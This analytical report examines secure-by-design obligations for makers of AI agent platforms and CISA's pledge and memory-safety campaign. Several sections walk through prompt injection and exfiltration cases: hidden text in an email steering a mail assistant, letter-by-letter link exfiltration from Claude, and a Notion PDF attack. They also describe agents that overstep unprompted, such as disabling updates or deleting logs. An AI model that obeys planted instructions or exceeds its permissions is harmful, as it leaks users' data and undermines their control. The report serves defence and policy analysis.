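# Secure by design for platforms that embed autonomous AI agents

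## How an agent platform works and how an attacker can steer it

Secure by design is the principle that a software product's maker, rather than its customers, should be responsible for making it safe from attack. Operating systems, browsers, office suites and developer tools now ship with AI agents, software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs, with little or no human input at each step. A product that embeds an agent and gives it access to data and tools is an agent platform. The model can read most of what its user can read and do much of what its user can do. This access makes the product useful but also vulnerable, because an attacker who gets the model to read a piece of text can sometimes steer it, and nobody knows a complete fix. How these products work determines what a maker should have to do before selling one and how a regulator could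 check.

### The parts of the platform, and one task followed through them

An agent combines ordinary software with at least one AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and predicts how it continues. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes three things around the model. Memory holds knowledge and records of earlier work. Tools are functions the agent can call to fetch information (search, read a file) or change things (send an email, run a command). The external environment is whatever the tools reach, such as web pages, mailboxes and databases. Security also depends on the standing instructions that the maker writes and the model receives with every task, and on the permissions granted to the agent, which determine what its tools may access.

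An assistant inside an office suite might, for example, be able to search a mailbox, read messages and send them. The office manager of a small firm asks it which invoices are due this week. The platform's code combines the standing instructions, a description of each tool, any notes from memory and the question into one long text, and passes it to the model. The model outputs more text. When that output is in the agreed format for a tool call, here a mailbox search for invoices, ordinary code runs the search with the manager's access rights and adds the results to the end of the long text. The model then runs again on the whole text. It may next output a call to open the first message, and the loop continues until it outputs an answer for the manager.

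In this loop, the model can act only through tools, which code runs under some permission. But all its input arrives as a single run of text, whoever wrote the pieces. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that an LLM has no built-in division between instructions and data. It only predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word.

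Kim and colleagues grade agents on seven design dimensions and find that flexibility trades off against security. The mail assistant is at or near the flexible end of the dimensions that matter most here. It takes in data from anyone who can send an email, can reach anything in the mailbox, and can act as well as read.

### A planted instruction

Suppose four messages in the mailbox match the search. Three are real invoices, and the fourth comes from a stranger who knows nothing about the firm except the manager's address. It looks like an invoice, but the stranger has added white text on a white background under the amount, asking any AI assistant that handles the mailbox to send the firm's correspondence about its bank account to an outside address. Once the agent has opened all four messages, the model has received the following.

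| Text | Who wrote it | What its author may ask of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The maker | To keep to the product's rules |
| Descriptions of the mail tools | The maker or a tool supplier | Nothing: they explain what the tools do |
| The question about invoices | The user | Any task within the user's own rights |
| Three invoices | Firms that sell to the user's employer | Nothing: they are material to read |
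| The message with the hidden passage | A stranger | Nothing: it is material to read |

Only the people involved know what the right-hand column says, and nothing in the text enforces it. If the model next outputs a search for messages about the bank account, the code checks whether this agent is allowed to search the mailbox, which it is. If the model then outputs a call to forward the results, the code checks whether the agent is allowed to send mail, which it also is. The manager gets a correct list of invoices, and the stranger gets the bank correspondence without having stolen a password or found a bug in the mail server. The attack can fail, because a model's output varies from one run to the next and the model may treat the passage as junk.

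This is an indirect prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to process. The attack is indirect when the attacker plants the text in content the agent will read. In a direct injection, the attacker controls part of the user's own input, for instance by getting someone to copy a doctored snippet from a web page and paste it into a chatbot.

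Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to the user, could steer the Bing chatbot in Microsoft Edge's sidebar when the chatbot read the page. They also warned, before most such products existed, that an attacker could use assistants that read and send email to steal data or to spread an injection from mailbox to mailbox like a computer worm.

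Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to break its safety rules. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as irrelevant to them, because they think a chatbot that embarrasses its vendor is the vendor's problem. On an agent platform, prompt injection usually harms the user, who has done nothing wrong.

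### The confused deputy

Security engineers use an older term, "confused deputy", for a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* takes the term from a mishap in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

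Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. He favoured capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who has no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler, and so cannot trick the compiler into writing to it.

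The mail assistant is a deputy of this kind, because the stranger has no rights in the mailbox and uses the assistant's instead. The comparison is imperfect, and the differences make the agent's case harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three: a probabilistic model, not fixed code, makes the decision; authority passes along a chain of people, agents and services; and the attacker's request arrives inside a document or email, not as an explicit command. Its worked example also starts with a request to summarise invoices. The first agent, which may only read, passes the stranger's request to a second agent that handles finance, and the read-only restriction is lost along the way. The payment service can verify which agent is calling but has no way to detect that an email prompted the call.

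According to *Silent Egress* (2026), it was unclear whom Hardy's compiler was serving, whereas an agent serves one known user but it is unclear what that user wanted. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" for this reason, and thinks there may never be a remedy for it as clean as the capability.

Some writers define a confused deputy attack more narrowly. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), it occurs only when the agent has permission for a resource and the user does not. The paper's example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can open a personnel database that the employee cannot. A maker can prevent this by limiting the agent to the rights of whoever is asking. That limit would not protect the mailbox, because the office manager is entitled to read the bank correspondence and forward it. The definition in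 *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) includes the mailbox because it covers cases where the agent is authorised but the use is not intended. This wider definition is the one that matters for indirect injection.

### Three conditions for theft

An injection does not always lead to harm. Willison argues that data theft requires a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The mail assistant has all three. Without access to the mailbox, it would have nothing worth stealing. If it read only text that the manager wrote, the stranger's passage would never reach the model. If it had no outward channel, the passage could still corrupt the list of invoices, but the assistant could not send out the bank correspondence.

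Outward channels are easy to overlook. In May 2026 Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email only the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images that loaded from outside websites, so opening a message triggered a request to a server the attacker chose. That request could carry a working download link to the user's files.

Willison's three conditions concern data theft. An agent that can delete records or pay bills can do damage without leaking any data, so untrusted content and the power to act are enough for sabotage and fraud. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent that installs security patches and has broad rights to change files. An insider asks it to apply a patch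 and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, although the insider is not allowed to delete them.

### Other ways in

Indirect injection is one attack class among several, an attack class being a family of attacks that share an underlying cause. Three others recur.

- Poisoned tools: an attacker hides instructions in the name or description of a tool, which the model reads in order to choose among tools, or puts malicious code in the tool itself.
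- Poisoned memory: planted text ends up among the agent's stored notes and, as TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported in August 2026, the agent can retrieve it as a trusted fact weeks later, in an unrelated task.
- Stolen agent credentials: an attacker copies the secret key or token with which an agent identifies itself to other services and uses it from elsewhere, with no need to fool the model at all.

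These overlap in practice, since an attacker can use an injection to poison a memory or steal a key. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published by OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, gives a longer list of ten categories, with real cases for most of them. In November 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft taxonomy, open for comment until December 18, that includes a new index of attacks on agents (NIST, 2026).

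### Flaws, incidents and agents that misbehave unprompted

A flaw is a single weakness in a single product. In July 2026 Willison reported one that Ayush Paul had found in Anthropic's Claude chatbot. Claude's tool for opening web pages refused any address that the model had made up, which should have stopped the model from writing private data into an address and visiting it. But the tool accepted links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and the model spelled out the user's name by following the links in order. Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow such links, which fixed that flaw but did not eliminate the class of attack. Willison's 2025 list of data-stealing injections starts with ChatGPT in April 2023 and includes products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly,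 usually by blocking the particular route by which the data left.

An incident is an event that harms someone's data or systems, or very nearly does. US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. The definition also covers violations of law and of security policy. An injection is an incident when a stranger uses it to empty the manager's mailbox, but a researcher who tries one on their own test account has only found a flaw.

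Agents can also do harm without an attacker. The Australian-led guidance notes that an agent whose goal is to keep a server running might switch off security updates because they require a restart. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), reserves the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. It counts actions that follow from a prompt injection as instructed by the attacker, so it does not treat the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. Sotiropoulos and colleagues likewise list hijacked goals and rogue agents as separate risks.

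The difference between an attacker steering an agent and the agent acting on its own is clear in theory but can be hard to establish after an incident. Deleted firewall logs look the same whether an outsider planted the request or the agent chose to delete them to free up disk space. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs a record of the text the model received before it acted.

### Who is responsible for which part

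The mail assistant involves five parties. The model developer trains the model. The maker builds the platform around it, writes the standing instructions, decides which tools are on by default and puts the product on the market. Tool suppliers write add-ons, many of which connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking tools to models. The deployer, here the manager's employer, runs the agent for its own purposes and sets permissions within the maker's limits. The user gives the agent its tasks.

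Official documents categorize the parties involved differently. ASD's ACSC addresses developers, vendors and operators. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) refers to model developers, deployers and users, so a company that builds a product on someone else's model doesn't obviously fit any category. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now often use for AI.)

One company can fill several roles, as Anthropic does when it sells an agent that runs on its own model. When different companies fill the roles, each controls only some of the defences against an attack. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram showed that hidden text in a PDF could make the agent in Notion, a workplace app for notes and documents, read a client list and send it to an outsider through a web search. Anthropic had trained the model, and Notion had built the search tool. Willison suggested that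 Notion could close this route by no longer accepting web addresses as search queries. But the agent also connected to outside services such as Gmail and GitHub, any of which might open another route. Notion let its end users decide whether to switch those on, and in Willison's judgement these users "are unlikely to understand the nature of the threat".

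## What secure by design asks of a maker

Software makers left security to their customers long before they sold agents. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance meant to shift that burden to the makers, and it expanded the guidance that October after comments from hundreds of people, companies and trade associations. The NSA, the FBI and agencies from twelve other countries co-signed the longer version. The agencies objected that makers shipped products, fixed flaws found later, and left customers to install the patches at their own expense.

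### What the term covers

CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* defines a product as secure by design when its maker has built it "in a way that reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" who try to reach devices, data or connected infrastructure. CISA expects such products to still have vulnerabilities, so "reasonably" does not mean completely. It bases its case on the observation that a fairly small number of root causes account for a large share of these vulnerabilities. A maker that removes one cause removes many flaws at once, including those nobody has found yet.

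Before anyone writes code, the maker draws up a threat model, a written account of what it wants to protect and from whom, and chooses features and protections to match. For the mail assistant, the threat model would have to include strangers who send the user email. The maker would then have to decide whether an agent that reads strangers' messages should also be able to send messages without asking the user.

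CISA counts secure by default as one form of secure by design, meaning a product is "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without added charge". CISA compares this to seat belts, which come with every new car. But defaults protect only the people who keep them. If the mail assistant arrived with sending switched off, the stranger's hidden passage could not make it email out the bank correspondence. Once the office manager switched sending on, the passage would work unless the maker had designed some other protection.

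Secure coding, which means writing programs without exploitable mistakes, is also only one part of secure by design. CISA recommends coding practices such as using programming languages that rule out memory errors. But the theft from the mailbox was possible because the maker chose to let an agent with broad permissions read text from anyone, not because of a coding mistake.

Completing a checklist does not make a maker secure by design. CISA suggests that makers publish which practices they follow from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, but warns that the framework is not a checklist and that no single piece of evidence proves a good programme. It wants makers to judge themselves by what happens to their customers rather than by their own effort and spending. However, CISA says that a maker that misses baseline security goals, for instance by letting its own staff log in without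 phishing-resistant authentication, "cannot be seen as delivering secure by design products".

### The three principles on an agent platform

CISA says its three principles apply to all AI systems, and to makers of both models and software. It adds that some of the detailed practices may need to change for AI. The guidance predates most agent platforms, so any account of how such a platform would violate each principle is an inference.

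**Own customers' security outcomes.** CISA mainly objects here to hardening guides, which explain how to make a product safe after buying it. Many customers never find the guide or lack the expertise to follow it, and millions repeat work that the maker could have done once. CISA would instead have makers ship products locked down, with a "loosening guide" that explains in plain language the risk of relaxing each protection.

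A maker would break this principle by shipping the mail assistant with every tool switched on and a hardening guide, in this case a help page advising users to watch what the assistant does. Notion's connections to Gmail and GitHub, which end users could switch on, are a harder case. Leaving a connection off until a user asks for it is the safer default, but the maker would also need a loosening guide to warn users that a connected mailbox brings in text from strangers and explain what that text could make the agent do. CISA wants products to repeat such warnings while an unsafe setting is on, as a car does when the driver has not buckled up, though it admits that too many alerts wear people out.

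CISA also criticises makers who fix one flaw and leave others like it elsewhere in the same product, as most vendors do when they fix data-stealing injections. For an ordinary flaw, CISA's answer is to remove the whole class. No maker can yet do that for prompt injection, so it would be unreasonable to treat every successful injection as a breach of the principle. But the routes by which data leaves the product consist of ordinary code, and the maker can list them and put a common limit on them. A maker leaves the underlying problem in place if it closes only the reported route, or if it responds to a theft by pointing out that the customer could have changed a setting. In that last case, CISA says the maker should consider making the setting the default, free of charge.

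**Be transparent and accountable.** Under this principle, makers publish their threat models, data on how customers use security features, and complete records of their vulnerabilities, including the root cause of each. CISA also wants them to list the components of their products, including the models and data in AI systems. It suggests publishing figures on privileges that customers have granted but never used. On an agent platform, that could be the share of users whose assistant is allowed to send email but never has.

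Some security staff object that so much openness gives attackers a roadmap. CISA replies that attackers are already doing well enough without one. This reply is more convincing for flaws the maker can patch than for flaws it cannot.

A maker of an agent platform would break the principle if its disclosure policy, the published rules for people who report flaws, excluded prompt injection. It would also break the principle by blocking an injection route on its own servers without leaving a public record, or by advertising how rarely attacks on the agent succeed without explaining which attacks the testers tried.

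**Lead from the top.** CISA argues that engineers cannot make a product secure if the company's leaders reward other priorities. It therefore asks companies to name a senior executive with power over product investment, report regularly to the board on customers' security, and consider security in pay and promotion. It wants security to come before new features and speed to market. A company would break this principle if it set an agent's launch date to match a competitor's and gave nobody responsible for security the power to delay it. Outsiders can check whether a company has named an executive, but they can rarely see whether that person has ever delayed a release.

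### The pledge and the list of bad practices

CISA turned these principles into more specific demands in two nonbinding documents. The *Secure by Design Pledge*, launched in 2024, has seven goals for makers of enterprise software. It doesn't cover consumer products, although their makers may report progress on them. CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) lists thirteen practices makers should avoid, mostly in products that serve critical infrastructure. The first version appeared in October 2024, and the agencies added three practices after receiving 78 public comments.

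The table combines the overlapping demands and shows how far each applies to an agent platform. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is a login that requires a second proof of identity besides the password. A CVE record is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

| Demand | Source | On an agent platform |
|---|---|---|
| MFA, at no extra cost | Pledge and list | Carries over for the people who log in |
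| No shared default passwords | Pledge and list | Carries over |
| Logs that show evidence of intrusion, at no extra cost | Pledge and list | Carries over, but the minimum contents are too thin |
| Easy security patches and a stated support period | Pledge and list | Carries over for ordinary code |
| No passwords or keys in source code | List | Carries over, including for the agent's own keys |
| Up-to-date encryption | List | Carries over |
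| No components with known exploited or critical flaws | List | Carries over for ordinary code; assumes a patch or a safe replacement |
| Removal of whole classes of vulnerability | Pledge and list | Assumes that the maker can remove the cause |
| A vulnerability disclosure policy | Pledge and list | The reporting channel carries over; the delay before publication assumes a coming fix |
| Complete and timely CVE records | Pledge and list | Assumes a distinct flaw in a particular product |

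Most of the first six rows concern the software around the model, which attackers can exploit like any other software. MFA would stop someone with a stolen password from logging in as the office manager and giving the assistant orders, but not someone who had stolen the agent's own credentials. The rule about keys in source code therefore matters more for an agent than for many other products.

Logs need the most adjustment. CISA's minimum covers sign-ins, access to business data and changes to settings. Under the bad-practices list, cloud services should keep these records for at least six months. For the mail assistant, such a log could show that the agent, acting under the manager's name, opened messages about the bank account. But the log need not include the text that the model received beforehand, so the stranger's instruction could be missing.

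The entry on known exploited flaws relies on CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. CISA and the FBI want makers to patch these before release. If a flaw enters the catalogue later, the maker has 30 days from when a patch for the affected component becomes available. A maker that believes the flaw cannot be exploited in its product must publicly explain why. This works because the catalogue lists individual flaws, but an agent platform can contain none of them and still be open to prompt injection.

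The demand to remove whole classes of vulnerability fits agents worst. One class on the list is command injection, in which an attacker's input runs as an operating system command. CISA and the FBI advise makers to keep the input clearly separate from the command, but an agent platform mixes instructions and input in the text it gives the model. The entry covers command strings, though, not text for a model, and it exempts programs that let users run commands on purpose, such as a terminal. A coding agent is partly such a program. The exemption makes sense when the user chose the command, but much less when the idea came from a web page the agent read.

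The pledge lets makers choose which classes of vulnerability to work on, and its examples are older ones: memory errors, cross-site scripting and SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database command. Its CVE goal leaves another gap because it requires records only for serious flaws that customers must patch themselves or that attackers are already exploiting. If a researcher reports an injection route and the maker closes it on its own servers before anyone exploits it, the maker doesn't have to publish a record under the pledge. The bad-practices list is stricter and calls for a record of every critical or high-impact flaw.

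A company could meet all seven goals and still sell the mail assistant unchanged. The office manager would log in securely, updates would install automatically, and researchers would have an address for their reports, but the stranger would still receive the bank correspondence.

### What the pledge achieved

When CISA launched the pledge, 68 companies had signed it, including some of the largest software makers. Two years later, in June 2026, the number had reached 367, according to *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a post by the security company Bright Defense. The increase shows interest in the pledge but doesn't measure security.

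The terms of the pledge make its effect on security very hard to measure. Each company promised a good-faith effort for one year and decided for itself how to show progress. It could cover all its products or begin with a few. To show progress on multi-factor authentication, it could publish adoption figures, write a blog post about its work, or take part in discussions of technical standards. A company that made no measurable progress was only encouraged to tell CISA what it had tried. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* is a page of links to the companies' own accounts, with a disclaimer that CISA endorses none of them. These accounts can show what one company did, but they don't share a measure that could be used to calculate the progress of all 367 companies.

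The number of published vulnerabilities is not a reliable measure of how secure a maker's software is. CISA warns that the number may rise at first when a maker takes the Secure by Design pledge seriously, because the maker looks harder and reports more. A company with fewer CVE records might have safer software, or it might be disclosing fewer of the vulnerabilities it finds.

There are no sanctions either. CISA states on the pledge page that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence".

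### The programme after April 2025

Three people led CISA's work on secure by design. Jack Cable left in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their departures on April 21. Neither Lord nor Zabierek gave a reason, according to CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign*. The Trump administration was making severe cuts at the agency, which lost about a third of its staff, and the homeland security secretary wanted to shrink its mission. Bridget Bean, the acting director, said CISA's approach to secure by design would evolve but its commitment to the principles had not changed.

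In January 2026, after the people who had run the pledge had left, CISA's website was still inviting companies to sign it. American agencies also joined the Australian-led guidance on agents. But CISA's leaders now describe their priorities in other terms. In October 2026 the agency published a four-year strategy, and *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as "still recovering from major workforce cuts". *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) covered an internal memo from the acting chief two weeks later. Secure by design is not one of the three priorities in that headline, although "systemic action" might include it.

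Much of the work on secure by design has moved outside government. Lord and Zabierek joined the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in July 2025, and launched a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute, on November 9, 2026. In July 2026, the industry group SAFECode and the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that writes security standards, released a guide to assessing software makers' practices. SAFECode also published updated guidance on the role of AI that month. Like CISA under the pledge, none of these organizations can compel a maker to do anything.

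### The case against a voluntary programme

ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* reported early criticism that the pledge's goals had no legal force, that signers might be able to pick the easy ones, and that CISA could do little if they did. Britain, by contrast, had already legislated against default passwords on smart devices. The later record supports the critics on every point except take-up. Companies signed, but nobody measured their progress in a comparable way, and the pledge gave CISA no means to punish those who did little.

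One defence of the programme is that it was a first step towards something stronger. According to Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023), observers saw the guidance as preparation for the Biden administration's plan to make software companies liable for vulnerabilities. Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, called the bad-practices list controversial because people in the industry thought it could also become the basis for a liability regime. They had some reason to worry, because once an official document lists a practice as dangerous, a company will find it harder to argue that nobody knew better. This defence is weaker for agent platforms, since neither the guidance nor the list names prompt injection.

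Cooperation was also easier without the threat of punishment. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, worked with CISA on the pledge and welcomed the agency's willingness to take feedback, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Promotes Secure by Design Principles with Industry Pledge*. This cooperation probably helped attract signers and may also help explain why the terms were so loose.

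CISA expected buyers to put pressure on makers that it could not apply itself. It urged customers to question their vendors and write security into purchasing rules, which it called "secure by demand". Bright Defense thinks companies can use the list of signers when they choose suppliers. A bank or a government department has the staff and purchasing power to make such demands. The office manager's employer has neither, and small firms like it were a large reason for shifting the burden to makers.

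Lord and Zabierek defend the programme for its wider influence. Lord said on leaving that it had become bigger than CISA, and Zabierek said it had changed how manufacturers and policymakers think about security. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, credits them with helping to persuade hundreds of companies to sign. That influence may well be real, but CISA's test for makers was whether customers ended up safer.

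The two founders' own account of the industry in late 2026 is close to the critics'. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) write that the industry's incentives still reward speed to market over customers' safety. AI tools are now finding many defects in software already on sale, and Zabierek and Lord believe these belong to the same classes that were most common twenty years ago. They want their institute to measure the state of software security and to change the market and policy incentives behind it.

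## What the memory-safety campaign shows about removing a class of flaw

Memory errors were already common twenty years ago, and governments have pushed harder to remove them than to remove any other class of flaw. They have become much rarer in Google's Android operating system. Looking at how Google achieved this, and how far other makers followed, can help a regulator judge what it can reasonably demand for other classes of flaw.

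### A write past the end of a buffer

A running program keeps its data in the computer's memory. A memory-safety flaw is a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, a program can write to a place in memory without checking what belongs there.

*Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026), a talk by a research manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows how a short login program can let in an intruder. The program reserves eight bytes of memory, called a buffer, for the password a user enters. It also keeps a number, initially zero, that records whether the login succeeded. The program copies the user's input into the buffer without checking its length. If someone enters twelve characters, those that don't fit overwrite whatever lies beyond the buffer, which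 can be that number. The input doesn't match the real password, but the program then checks only whether the number is still zero. It no longer is, so the program lets the intruder in. Even the real password is a byte too long, because it has eight characters and C adds a zero byte to mark the end of a text.

Rust, a language designed for the same kind of low-level work, prevents this in two ways. A Rust buffer carries its own length, so if a program tries to write to the twelfth place in a buffer of eight, a built-in check stops the program. The compiler catches other mistakes before the program runs. It tracks which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory and rejects any program that might use a piece after giving it back. That mistake, called a use after free, is the other main kind of memory flaw.

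A program that stops can still cause trouble. Wallach traces a November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare to a Rust program that halted when a value it needed was missing. But an attacker who can crash a program gains much less than one who can take it over.

### What happened on Android

For years, people arguing for safer languages have said that memory-safety flaws account for roughly 70% of vulnerabilities. Wallach, drawing on Microsoft data from 2023, applies that figure to reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Microsoft Windows and Google's Chrome browser. Others apply it only to high-severity or critical flaws, so it is best read as a rough description of large, old programs in C and C++, and it no longer holds for Android.

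In 2019, memory flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Around that time, the Android team began writing new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone, apart from fixing bugs. By 2024 the share had dropped to 24%, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it was below 20% in 2025.

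This happened even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities have a half-life. Most are in new or recently changed code, and people gradually find and fix them. If the average flaw survives for λ years, the share of the original flaws that remains after t years is e^(−t/λ). Google's simulation used an average of 2.5 years, at which the number of flaws halves about every 21 months and five-year-old code has about 14% of its original flaws, a 7.4-fold drop. Alexopoulos and colleagues, whose 2022 study of open-source software Google cites, measured longer lifetimes, which imply a 3.4-fold drop over five years.

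In the simulation, the code base doubled every six years and the move to memory-safe languages took ten years. The number of memory flaws fell while the amount of unsafe code was still growing, because less and less of that code was new.

These are Google's own figures. The number of memory flaws fell along with their share, to an estimated 36 for 2024, despite a slight rise in 2023, so the share did not fall only because people found more flaws of other kinds. It is less clear how much of the decline came from the change of language, because Google was also making its old C and C++ code safer in those years.

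Comparing the languages directly gives stronger evidence. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025, and Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in them, which it fixed before release. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. One flaw is a tiny sample, and people have had less time to search the newer code. Even if fifty more turned up, the rate in Rust would still be about a hundred times lower than in C and C++.

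### From advice to a deadline

The NSA advised developers to adopt memory-safe languages in late 2022. Google published Android figures that supported the advice soon afterwards, as Malwarebytes' *Android is slowly mastering memory management vulnerabilities* (2022) noted. In December 2023 CISA published *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies asked software makers for something more specific than the earlier advice, a "memory safety roadmap" explaining how they would remove memory-safety flaws from their products. They also wanted each company to publicly name the senior staff responsible for its roadmap. Early in 2024 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director called on the whole industry to adopt memory-safe languages, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

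CISA and FBI set the deadline in October 2024, in the first version of the bad-practices list. They called it dangerous for makers of products used in critical infrastructure not to have published a roadmap by January 1, 2026. In the second version, they explained that a roadmap should set out which parts of a product the maker would deal with first, such as code that faces the network or handles encryption, and that the maker should show the plan would significantly reduce memory flaws. Products whose support would end before 2030 were exempt. CISA and FBI also called it dangerous to use C or C++ in new product lines when a safe alternative was readily available.

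The campaign continued after Lord and Zabierek, who had run secure by design at CISA, announced their departures. Two months later, in June 2025, CISA and the NSA issued joint guidance on memory-safe languages. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) described these languages as "the most comprehensive mitigation" for memory-safety flaws. The agencies also accepted that unsafe languages sometimes remain "practical necessities", according to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*.

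Nobody seems to have counted how many makers met the deadline, but at least two published roadmaps. Adobe's, last updated in November 2025, covers its desktop products. Adobe plans to write new safety-critical components in the memory-safe languages Rust and Swift, and to either rewrite the riskier old components or test them heavily and isolate them from the rest of the system. F5, which sells networking and security products, promises to steadily reduce the high-risk unsafe code in its products. Google described its strategy in 2024, before the deadline existed. It planned to use memory-safe languages for new code and continue working on its existing C++.

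A published roadmap is weak evidence of progress. Adobe's has no starting figure, numerical target or dates, so a customer couldn't use it to tell in 2028 whether Adobe had kept its word. Jack Cable, then at CISA, told The Record that the agency planned to find a civil-society partner to give an independent view of the progress of companies that had signed its pledge, but no such review seems to have appeared. The evidence that the method works therefore comes mostly from Google, and it is unknown how widely other makers have adopted it.

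### Objections to changing languages

The most common objection is cost. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines of code, or $1,000 a line. Google argues that makers don't need to rewrite most of it. The company instead worked on getting new Rust code to run safely with old C++ code, and the new code has been less work to maintain. Vander Stoep reports that Android's developers spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and have to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of these developers work in both languages, so the difference probably isn't due to better programmers choosing Rust.

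This answer leaves the old code in place. Google expects some of its own to remain "for the foreseeable future", according to ITPro's *Inside Google's "promising and pragmatic" approach*. Makers also rely on code they don't control, and the FBI and CISA found that more than half of critical open-source projects use unsafe languages. The half-life that makes old code tolerable depends on how fast people find flaws, and the published estimates come from years when people searched with weaker tools. Faster AI tools could help makers clean up old code sooner, but they could also help attackers find flaws that used to be too hard to find.

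Critics also point out that Rust lets programmers bypass some of its safety checks. Some code has to control hardware directly or exchange data with C, and the compiler can't check all of this. Programmers can mark such a block "unsafe" and take responsibility for it themselves. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Its one near miss, a buffer overflow in a library for AVIF images, was also in an unsafe block. The flaw was impossible to exploit because Android's memory allocator, which gives programs memory, places guard pages around large buffers.

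Vander Stoep replies that unsafe Rust has proved much less error-prone than C and C++, perhaps because most of Rust's checks still apply inside unsafe blocks and reviewers examine them more closely. Because the blocks are labeled, reviewers know where to look, whereas in a C program the mistake could be on almost any line.

Memory safety does not prevent many other kinds of flaw. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports fixes for vulnerabilities of all kinds. Wallach notes that rewriting everything in Rust would not stop attacks such as Spectre, which extract secrets by measuring a processor's timing. A memory-safe program can also misread a file. Google argues that memory flaws tend to be more severe than others and easier to reach remotely, so removing them reduces risk by more than their number suggests. That is a good reason to start with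 memory flaws, but the others still need to be addressed.

Hardware can also protect memory without a change of programming language. On the iPhone 17 and Apple's M5 Macs, the processor attaches a four-bit tag to each piece of memory and to each pointer (a stored address) to it. If a program tries to write across a tag boundary, the processor halts it. CHERI, another hardware design, stores the limits of each piece of memory together with its address. Either design could protect C code that nobody will rewrite, but only on machines with the new chips.

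Fil-C, a memory-safe version of C, needs no special chip, but Rebert (2026), in *Memory Safety at Scale*, quotes estimates that it uses up to four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory. Rebert, who works on memory safety at Google, thinks hardware protection would still be useful after a "great rewrite", because some C code would survive and because firmware has to deal with devices that a language's rules don't cover. Hardware protection therefore seems to complement safe languages rather than replace them.

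### Translating old code with AI

AI has started to make rewriting old code practical. In 2026 Google used it to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. The team relied on differential fuzzing, which feeds the same large set of generated inputs to both versions and looks for differences. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the new library was as fast as the old one, but the AI's translations still needed human oversight.

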